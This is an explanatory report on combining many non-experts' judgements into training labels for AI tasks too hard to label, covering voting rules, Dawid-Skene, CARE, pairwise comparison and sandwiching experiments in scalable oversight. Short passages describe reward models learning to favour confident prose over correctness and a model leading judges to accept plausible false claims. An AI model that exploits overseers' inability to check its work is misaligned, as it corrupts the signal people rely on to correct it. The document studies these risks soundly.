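# Aggregated non-expert judgements as supervision for AI tasks that are hard to label

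## Why some AI tasks are hard to label

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgements. A person marks an output right or wrong, or picks the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs that people approved. This method depends on people being able to judge the outputs correctly. Few people can tell whether an answer to a graduate-level chemistry question is correct, or whether a change to a large codebase leaves a security hole. Experts who can tell charge a lot for their time, and they do not always agree with each other.

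One way around the shortage is to ask many non-experts, combine their judgements by a fixed rule, and use the result in place of an expert's judgement. A *non-expert judge* is a person who cannot reliably settle the question alone. An *expert label* is a judgement by someone qualified in the field. It costs more than a non-expert's judgement and can still be wrong. The *ground truth* is the correct answer. Researchers know it in experiments and hide it from the judges, but outside experiments often nobody knows it.

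### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The simplest training signal is a labelled example, which pairs an input with the answer a person considers right. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to give that answer to that input and to similar ones. When developers knowingly train on labels that are noisy, partial or indirect, researchers call this *weak supervision*.

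For many tasks, nobody can write down a single right answer, or doing so would take too long. Developers instead ask judges which of two outputs is better, which is called a *pairwise comparison*. Training uses far more outputs than people could read, so developers first train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output the judges would prefer. The main model then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards outputs that score high. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

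The reward model predicts the judges' approval, which mostly matches quality as long as they can check the work. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example where approval and quality diverge because the judges cannot tell, just from reading a model's code, whether it will run. They have to rely on something else, perhaps tidy comments or a confident explanation. One judge misreading one answer has little effect among thousands of comparisons, but if most judges favour confident prose, the reward model learns that preference as reliably as it learns anything true about code, and the main model is then trained on that preference.

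### Four reasons why a judge cannot settle the question

The most obvious reason is that labellers may lack the expertise. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer by searching the web. Experts with doctoral training in the subject answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly even with web access, according to the figures repeated in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of benchmark descriptions. Each question has four options, so the non-experts scored only nine percentage points above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

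AI models have since outscored both groups. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions. LLM Reference's leaderboard page *GPQA* listed 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. These scores are only loosely comparable with the human scores of 65% and 34%, which come from the wider question set. Rein and colleagues also chose the Diamond questions partly by human performance, keeping those that expert testers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Still, a chemist hired today to label a leading model's answers to questions like these would probably correct few mistakes and might introduce some.

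A task can be hard to label because the judge has the skill but not the time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The questions came from a reading test called QuALITY. Participants answered 49% correctly, while the best published result for people without a time limit is about 94%.

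Some AI tasks are hard to label because the time and expertise required are expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) describes a developer who wants to know whether AI-written software contains security vulnerabilities. Good labels would require specialists to separate secure code from subtly insecure code, and the new code may look little like anything in which people have found vulnerabilities before. The developer can get such labels in principle, but can afford only a few.

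Other tasks have no ground truth that anyone can obtain. AISI gives research advice as an example of a task without a uniquely verifiable solution. Whether a proposed line of research was a good idea may become clear in five years, or never, since nobody runs the alternative. Evaluators are likely to meet such tasks more often. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are so close to the ceiling that the test has little left to measure. It recommends hard-to-grade tasks among the replacements, such as writing a law review article or a paper that wins a conference prize, where the only available measure is human readers' opinions.

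Experts also disagree. Their 65% accuracy on GPQA means they departed from the official answer about one time in three. Agreement can be even lower on open-ended questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better, and estimated their agreement before any discussion at 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Disagreement of this kind can have two causes. The item may have one correct label that some people miss, as when they judge whether a molecule has a given structure. Or it may support several defensible readings that different people consistently apply, which may well be the case when they judge whether a remark is offensive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical framework around this distinction. A larger labelling budget helps in the first case,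 but in the second there may be no single correct label, and a majority vote would record which reading is more popular.

### Random error and shared error

Whether a crowd of weak judges can replace an expert depends more on how much their errors overlap than on how often each judge errs. A made-up example with five judges and four questions shows this.

| Question | Correct answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority vote |
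|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | C | A | A | A (right) |
| 2 | C | C | D | C | C | A | C (right) |
| 3 | B | D | D | B | D | D | D (wrong) |
| 4 | D | B | D | D | D | D | D (right) |

The judges make eight mistakes. Four are *random errors*, scattered over questions 1, 2 and 4, and the vote removes them all. The other four are *shared errors* on question 3, where option D looks right to anyone who half-remembers the subject. Adding five more judges who half-remember it the same way would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

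The GPQA figure of 34% is compatible with either pattern. If 34% of non-experts chose the right option on every question and the other 66% split evenly over the three wrong ones, at 22% each, the right answer would be the most popular and a large enough crowd would get nearly every question right. If the 66% all chose the same wrong option instead, the crowd would get every question wrong, even though individual accuracy would still be 34%. Real questions lie somewhere between these two cases, and we can't tell where from an average score.

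Chew and colleagues put the same point in a formula. On an underlying numerical scale they write a judge's label as

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

where μ is the true value for the item, β is an error that comes from the item itself (it is ambiguous, or misleading), ρ is the judge's own stable tendency, such as strictness or lack of training, and σ is passing noise such as tiredness. Now average the labels of *n* judges on one item. If their tendencies and lapses are independent and centre on zero, the variance of the part due to ρ and σ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so 25 judges cut its typical size to a fifth. The term β is the same for everybody and stays exactly as large as it was. If the judges also have a tendency in common, because they all come from the same background or read the same misleading web page, that part of ρ stays too.

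Chew and colleagues fitted a version of this model to 500 items on which four annotators had each decided whether one sentence follows from another. The variance in the tendency to err was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between labelling rounds. The part that stays, the differences between items, therefore made up about four-fifths of the variation that the model assigned to these three sources. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher on items that counted as ambiguous.

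That is good evidence that mistakes cluster, but weaker evidence about how often a majority is wrong, because Chew and colleagues treated the annotators' consensus as the truth and identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. The result also reversed when they defined errors differently. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the labels and explanations. When only the labels that annotators then rejected as their own mistakes counted as errors, the variance between items fell to about zero and the variance between annotators rose to 1.41. An estimate of shared error therefore needs a ground truth from outside the group of judges.

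### Testing supervision with a hidden answer

The general problem is called *scalable oversight*. Bowman and colleagues define it as the ability to supply reliable supervision, whether as labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach and pass human performance. Mallen and Belrose prefer an older definition, the problem of training and evaluating a system when accurate feedback is too expensive to give often. Panels of non-experts are a candidate solution under both definitions because they are cheaper than specialists and would still be available for questions on which no specialist is good enough.

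Such a method is hard to test because if nobody can judge the model's answers, nobody can tell whether the method worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then use the technique being tested to try to get reliable performance out of the model, without any help from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result against what the model does under their own careful supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the technique and start again. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

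Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version, with two changes. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The tasks were the timed reading test, in which participants had too little time, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects that participants lacked knowledge of. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without. The table gives the accuracy of four of the five, the model's best score without a human, and published estimates for experts.

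| | MMLU (lacking expertise) | QuALITY (lacking time) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimate) | 90% | 94% |

Bowman and colleagues stress that people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either did alone. The two rows for votes bear more directly on aggregation. Without the model, voting added nine points on the MMLU exam questions and about one on the QuALITY stories. Perhaps the participants knew different parts of chemistry and law and could fill each other's gaps, whereas people who skimmed a story all missed the same late chapters. With four people and 100 questions, the difference could also be chance. Agreement did not guarantee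 a correct answer. When the assisted group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims from the model, and four people who consult the same model can all accept the same one.

Participants had an easier job than real overseers would, partly because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also excluded the strongest participant on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because someone that good is no longer a non-expert. The exclusion is reasonable given the design, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help.

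Sandwiching requires experts to outperform the model, and their lead is shrinking on the tasks that are easiest to grade. A model that scores 96% on GPQA no longer falls between the non-experts and the experts, as one scoring 50% would, so researchers who use GPQA have to rely on the answer key alone or supervise a weaker model. Others have moved to tasks where experts still have an advantage. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software requirements. A non-expert user guides a model in writing a program's specification, and the paper measures success by how close the result comes to what expert supervision achieves. Many experiments replace the human judges with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper than paying people but assumes that weak models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

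### From the question to the trained model

A developer who wants to train a model on non-expert judgements must first decide who the judges are, what they may look up, and whether they choose an answer, compare two answers or do something easier, such as say which option is certainly wrong. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several judgements into one label; the most familiar is a majority vote. The same budget can pay for many opinions on a few items, single opinions on many items, or a handful of expert labels. What the model learns from the resulting labels may be better or worse than the labels themselves. Finally, someone has to check the model against answers that did not come from the same judges. GPQA has an answer key for this, but research proposals are checked by another group of people, who may share the first group's mistakes.

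## Combining several judgements of the same item

The simplest aggregation rule is the majority vote, which uses the answer most judges chose as the label. More elaborate rules give some judges' votes more weight.

### Majority vote and Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is under ideal conditions. An odd number *n* of judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one judge got the question wrong tells you nothing about whether another did. The majority is then right with probability

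P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* judges are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority.

If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least six of them are right, and so that the majority vote is right, is about 75%. If each judge is right slightly less than half the time, the majority vote is right even less often than a single judge.

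| Independent judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Real crowds gain much less than Condorcet's formula predicts. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 376 people rated how likely 1,200 general-knowledge claims were to be true, from 0 to 100%. Half the claims were true. The average participant was on the right side of 50% for about 62% of the claims. For independent judges of that accuracy, the formula predicts that a majority vote will be right 80% of the time with eleven judges and more than 99% of the time with 101. The actual majority vote's accuracy approached 70% once there were ten or more ratings per claim. The formula overestimated the gain because people tended to misjudge the same claims.

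### What correlated errors cost

The overlap between judges can be expressed as a number. Score each judge 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the correlation between two judges' scores across many questions. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, the variance of the average of *n* votes is

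(s² / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

where s² is the variance of a single vote. A panel of *m* independent judges would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 25 judges are equivalent to 25/5.8, or about four, independent judges. The first five are equivalent to 2.8, so the other twenty add only 1.5, which matters when a developer decides whether to buy repeat votes. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is five here, however many judges are added.

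The effective number measures how much the average vote fluctuates, and it can make a panel seem more accurate than it is. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on half the questions, which are easy, and 40% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. Average accuracy is 60%, the correlation between judges is 0.17, and eleven judges have an effective number of about four. Their majority is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 25% of the misleading ones. That is 62% overall, less than the 65% that a majority of three independent judges with 60% accuracy would reach.

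Researchers have measured these correlations for panels of language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those items were answers of "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

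*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, so their judgements provide only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors, so a developer can't assume that a mixed panel of models is independent. People who hear the same arguments in a debate before voting may also share errors.

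### Weighting judges by their accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful judge and a careless one equally. If errors are independent and each judge's accuracy *p* is known, the best rule for a yes-or-no question gives each vote the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. This quantity is called the log-odds. It follows from Bayes' rule, under which each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. A judge who guesses gets zero. Someone who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, and their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

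With more than two options, p/(1 − p) is multiplied by the number of wrong options, provided that mistakes are spread evenly among them. On a question with four options, a judge who is right 34% of the time, like the non-experts on GPQA, would get a weight of 0.44, slightly more than a judge who is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If most mistakes fall on one tempting option, this weight is too high.

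### Estimating accuracy without an answer key: Dawid-Skene

Measuring a judge's accuracy directly requires questions with known answers, which hard-to-label tasks lack. In 1979 the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the judges' error rates and the correct labels together, using only the votes. The invented example below shows a simplified version of their method, with five judges voting on whether each of six changes to a program is safe. The algorithm does not use the "Correct" column.

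| Change | Correct | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes (wrong) |

1. *Guess the labels.* Start with the majority vote, which is wrong on change 6.
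2. *Estimate each judge's error rate.* Compare each judge with the guessed labels. A and B agree with five of the six, while C, D and E agree with four.
3. *Reweight the votes.* An accuracy of 5/6 gives a weight of ln 5 = 1.61, and 4/6 gives ln 2 = 0.69. On change 6, "no" now has 3.22 (A and B) against 2.08 for "yes" (C, D and E), so the label switches to "no", which is correct. The other labels stay as they were.
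4. *Repeat.* Against the new labels, A and B score six out of six, and C, D and E score three. The last three now have zero weight. Nothing else changes, so the process stops.

A perfect score would give an infinite weight, so programmers cap the weight. The full algorithm keeps a probability for each label instead of making a firm choice, as this example does. It also estimates a table of error rates for each judge, with separate entries for safe and unsafe changes. The table makes it possible to detect judges like D, who approves everything. D's "yes" carries no information because it is equally likely whether the change is safe or not. Statisticians call this back-and-forth procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM. Depending on the first guess, it can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

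Stinson and colleagues tried a version adapted to ratings on a scale. With 50 or more ratings per claim, it was about 83% accurate, compared with 70% for the majority vote. It did about as well as a method that used the correct answers to 600 other claims to measure each person's accuracy and overconfidence. Some of the gain came from using the participants' confidence, since simply averaging 100 ratings gave about 75%. The method needs several ratings from each person because one rating isn't enough to estimate that person's accuracy.

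Similarly, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 exam, mathematics and common-sense questions, weighting each model by a single reliability estimated without labels. The panel answered 76.9% correctly, 2.0 points more than its best member, and weights fitted to labelled questions gave a statistically indistinguishable result. The weights added 5.5 points, and using each model's probabilities for all the answers, rather than only its top choice, added 8.4. These figures imply that a plain majority vote would have scored about 63%, well below the best single model.

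### When judges share an error

Dawid-Skene assumes that judges' votes are independent once the true answer is fixed:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · … · P(yₙ | x)

where x is the true answer and y₁ to yₙ are the votes. If this holds, the truth is the only thing that can make judges agree more often than chance, and a judge who agrees with others is probably accurate. If two judges have the same misconception, their agreement counts in their favour too.

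Suppose a second panel, made up of H, J and K, looks at the same six changes. H and J learnt from the same misleading tutorial and always vote alike. They are both wrong on three of the changes, while K is wrong on only one.

| Change | Correct | F | G | H | J | K | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
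| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |

H and J agree with the majority on five changes, F and G on four, and K on three. After reweighting, H and J have a combined weight of 3.22 on change 4, against 1.39 for the other three judges, so the correct majority label is replaced by a wrong one. In the next round, H and J match every label, while K, the most accurate judge on the panel, matches two of six and gets a negative weight. The procedure stops with three correct labels, one fewer than the majority vote.

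*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgements of 11 to 20 language models on public datasets and scored several aggregation rules against the datasets' reference labels. Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three of the six classification and preference datasets and lost on the other three, twice by about 15 points.

| Dataset | What the models judged | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
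|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | which chatbot reply people preferred | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | which reply is better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | which reply is safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | which forum reply people preferred | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
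| Summarize | which summary is better | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The last two columns are versions of CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose. CARE treats the judges' scores as depending on the output's true quality and on other hidden factors that sway many judges at once, such as length or style. CARE-SVD first measures which judges' scores still vary together after accounting for all the other judges. It separates links between a few particular judges from broad patterns that affect many of them, and extracts the hidden factors from the broad patterns. It then takes the strongest factor to be quality and gives the most weight to the judges whose scores follow it most closely. CARE-Tensor, which is meant for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then estimates the factors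 from how the three groups' scores vary together.

On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors that CARE-SVD set aside had a 0.49 correlation with review length, so the method seems to pick up the kind of influence it is meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues also tested dummy answers that contain no solution. A majority of the models accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted them, but it accepted the word "Solution" 37% of the time, compared with 56% for the majority.

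The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If they all respond more to confident prose than to correctness, the method will score confidence instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated items when this is a concern. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets in the table, but CARE-SVD beat it on only three, and a developer without labels would not know which version had done better.

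It is also unclear how well this carries over to people. Correlations between models are easy to measure because a developer can have every model score every item. Two people may have labelled few or none of the same items, which Stinson and colleagues give as the reason that shared errors are hard to model in a human crowd.

### Surprisingly popular answers

All the rules so far favour answers chosen by many judges or by judges with a good record. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can pick a minority's answer to a single question without any record of how the judges did on other questions. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts how many judges will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that turns out more popular than the judges predicted.

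Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is far better known. 65% of people say yes and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 35% say no, but they know that the mistake is common and expect 75% of people to say yes. The average prediction is then about 85% for "yes" and 15% for "no". The rule picks "no" because 35% of people chose it, more than the 15% predicted.

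The reasoning behind the rule compares two possible worlds. In the real one, 35% of people answer "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 10% would. Someone who isn't sure which world they live in will predict a share between 10% and 35%, so the average prediction has to fall below the 35% who actually say "no". The same argument works for any correct answer, as long as three conditions hold:

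- People have to be more likely to choose an answer when it is true than when it is false. In practice, some judges must know something relevant.
- They have to report their answers and predictions honestly.
- They need a roughly shared and accurate idea of how the votes would fall in each case, and they have to update it sensibly on what they know.

The last condition is hard to meet. If some panel members hold a false belief and know that most others reject it, their predictions can make the false answer look surprisingly popular. If nobody on the panel knows anything about the question, there is no informed minority to find.

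Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and auction prices of artworks. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by the judges' confidence. PsyPost reports that Seung calls the rule elitist, because it is meant to identify people with expert knowledge, but also democratic, because nobody has to decide beforehand who they are. The rule would be useful to a developer whose panel happens to include one or two people who know the field. However, it requires a second question on every item, and the judges have to be able to guess what other people will think of, for example, an unfamiliar chemistry problem.

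### How human crowds compare with experts

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues ran an early and influential test of online labellers in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to redo five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and collected ten labels for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

| Task | Items | Ten non-experts combined | Comparison |
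|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in another study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | experts agree with each other on 91–96% |
| Say which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | no expert figure |
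| Pick the meaning of "president" in a text | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

On the emotion ratings, it took four non-experts on average to match one expert. Anger took only two, surprise took nine, and even ten did not match an expert on fear. On the "president" task, the crowd disagreed with the expert label once, by nine votes to one, and the expert label was wrong.

Snow and colleagues also weighted the workers' votes using items with known expert labels. This is similar to Dawid-Skene, but the answers don't have to be estimated. It added an average of 4.0 points for the sentence pairs and 3.4 for the order of events. Snow and colleagues then trained a simple word-counting program to predict emotions from headlines. On five of the seven scales, training on one non-expert label per headline worked better than training on a single expert's labels. They think this may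 be because several workers contributed to each set of labels, so no one person's habits dominated. The programs predicted poorly either way, with average correlations between 0.12 and 0.19, so the result is only weak evidence of what a modern model would learn.

None of these tasks was hard for the judges. Snow and colleagues had picked them because they seemed natural and easy for non-experts to learn. Anyone who reads English well can tell that "oil prices drop" follows from "crude oil prices slump". The workers knew enough to answer but lacked training and sometimes care, and averaging is good at correcting the resulting errors.

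Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of news articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The participants saw only the headline and opening lines, and took about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, with up to 30 minutes for each in the initial trial. The researchers averaged the lay ratings, giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight.

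The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles. When participants could see who had published the article, the average of eight lay ratings correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average of 22 correlated at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals, at about $0.90 per article for ten ratings.

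That comparison somewhat favours the crowd because it uses the average of three fact-checkers, while the 0.62 is the correlation between individual fact-checkers. An average is less noisy, so it is easier to agree with. A fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the others would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. By that measure, 22 laypeople who did no research fall only slightly short of one professional.

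The crowd did worse on articles where the fact-checkers disagreed. Allen and colleagues found that 26 laypeople would rate a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true 90–92% of the time for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74–78% of the time for the rest. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the "right" answer for a disputed article is only the opinion of two fact-checkers against a third. Allen and colleagues also couldn't check how Facebook had chosen the articles.

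People who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Selecting only the higher-scoring half roughly halved the number of people needed to match the level of agreement among the fact-checkers, but a crowd of 26 drawn from that half did not do significantly better than a mixed one.

In both studies, people had some means of judging what they were asked about. Ordinary readers can judge a news headline using cues such as how plausible the claim is and who published it, but most have very little basis for judging a proof or a change to a cryptography library. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, which are closer to these harder cases, a vote among unaided people stayed far below the experts' level.

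### How much confidence a combined label deserves

A developer may want to train only on labels that are likely to be right, or give them more weight, so it helps if the aggregation rule gives a reliable probability that each label is correct. A rule is *calibrated* if, among the labels to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested this on 39 datasets labelled by people. They found that majority voting is underconfident when the share of votes is used as its confidence, while Dawid-Skene and similar methods are overconfident.

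Both results make sense given the mathematics above. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, about 60% of them will vote for the correct answer, but the majority will be right 98% of the time. The vote share therefore understates how reliable the label is. Singer and colleagues prove that, in a large crowd of independent voters, the vote share can be calibrated only if the voters are almost always right. Dawid-Skene overstates the label's reliability because it counts every vote as new evidence, even votes that repeat the same mistake.

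The combined probability can depend heavily on how much the judges' evidence overlaps. Suppose ten people each say that a claim is 70% likely to be true. If their opinions rest on entirely separate evidence, combining them by Bayes' rule gives 99.98%. If they have all read the same article, the answer is still 70%. If they are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, like the ten models above, it is about 95%. Stinson and colleagues found that human ratings overlapped partially, so treating them as independent gave overconfident results and treating them as fully overlapping gave underconfident ones.

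A small set of items with known answers can correct much of this. Singer and colleagues used temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, using the *T* that best fits the known answers. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Temperature scaling cut Dawid-Skene's average calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 13.6 to 5.9 percentage points, but cut the majority vote's only from 12.0 to 10.6. Stinson and colleagues got well-calibrated results on new claims using 100 or fewer labelled claims.

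Temperature scaling changes the confidence but never the chosen label, so it cannot correct wrong answers. Known answers can also be used in the aggregation itself, to help identify reliable judges. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) review earlier work in which even a few known answers improved accuracy, and such answers were considered essential when judges were unreliable overall or biased in the same direction.

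The methods in this section also assume that judges can give the same answer. Ten people asked to translate a paragraph or correct an essay will produce ten different texts, so there are no matching answers to count. Braylan and colleagues instead measure how far apart the answers are and favour those close to the answers of reliable judges. They do this for translations, rankings and boxes drawn on images, but the approach needs a distance measure suited to the task, and a good one may not exist for long open-ended answers.

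## Asking which of two answers is better

Pairwise comparison lets researchers count votes even on long, open-ended answers. If ten people read the same two essays and each picks the better one, there are ten votes to count.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

A judge who scores answers from 1 to 10 has to decide what a 7 means. Suppose a strict judge gives answer A a 5 and a lenient judge gives answer B a 7. B's extra two points may reflect a better answer or a kinder judge. If one judge reads both answers, the judge's strictness affects both equally and cancels out. Write a score as *s* + ρ, where *s* is how good the answer seems and ρ is the judge's leniency. A comparison depends only on the difference:

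(s_A + ρ) − (s_B + ρ) = s_A − s_B

Comparing two answers cancels a judge's bias only if the bias affects both answers equally. A judge who favours long answers still gives the longer one an advantage. A convincing but false step in one answer also skews the comparison, and other judges will probably believe it too.

### From votes to a score gap

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn comparisons into scores. He assumed that a judge's impression of each item is its true quality plus random noise, and that the judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. With noise that follows a bell curve, the probability that A wins is

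P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / σ)

where σ is the size of the noise in the difference and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952 with a formula that is easier to compute:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Both formulas give 50% when the scores are equal and approach 100% as A pulls ahead. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap between the scores as the log-odds of A winning:

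s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If seven of ten judges prefer A, the value of *p* that makes this result most likely is 0.7, so the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A vote of nine to one gives a gap of about 2.20.

Ten votes are often too few to show which of two answers is better. If the answers were equally good, one of them would still get seven or more votes about a third of the time.

### Fitting three answers at once

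Suppose ten judges compare each pair among three answers.

| Pair | Votes | Gap from this pair alone | Votes predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7–3 | 0.85 | 6.8–3.2 |
| B and C | 7–3 | 0.85 | 6.8–3.2 |
| A and C | 8–2 | 1.39 | 8.2–1.8 |

The first two gaps add up to 1.69, but the direct comparison of A and C gives only 1.39. No set of scores matches all three results exactly, so the usual method chooses the scores that make the 30 votes as likely as possible. With those scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

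A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. Because A is as far above 10 as C is below it, the scores have the form *x*, 0 and −*x*, and A's predicted wins have to come to 15:

10 / (1 + e^−x) + 10 / (1 + e^−2x) = 15

*x* = 0.5 gives 13.5 wins, *x* = 1 gives 16.1, and *x* = 0.76 gives 15.0, so the fitted scores are 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to all three scores would not change any predictions.

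### How the same formula trains a reward model

Making the votes as likely as possible is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. Each vote then adds

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)))

where *r* is an answer's score. Reward models for RLHF commonly use this loss. In the example above, each answer had its own adjustable number. A reward model instead calculates *r* from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged.

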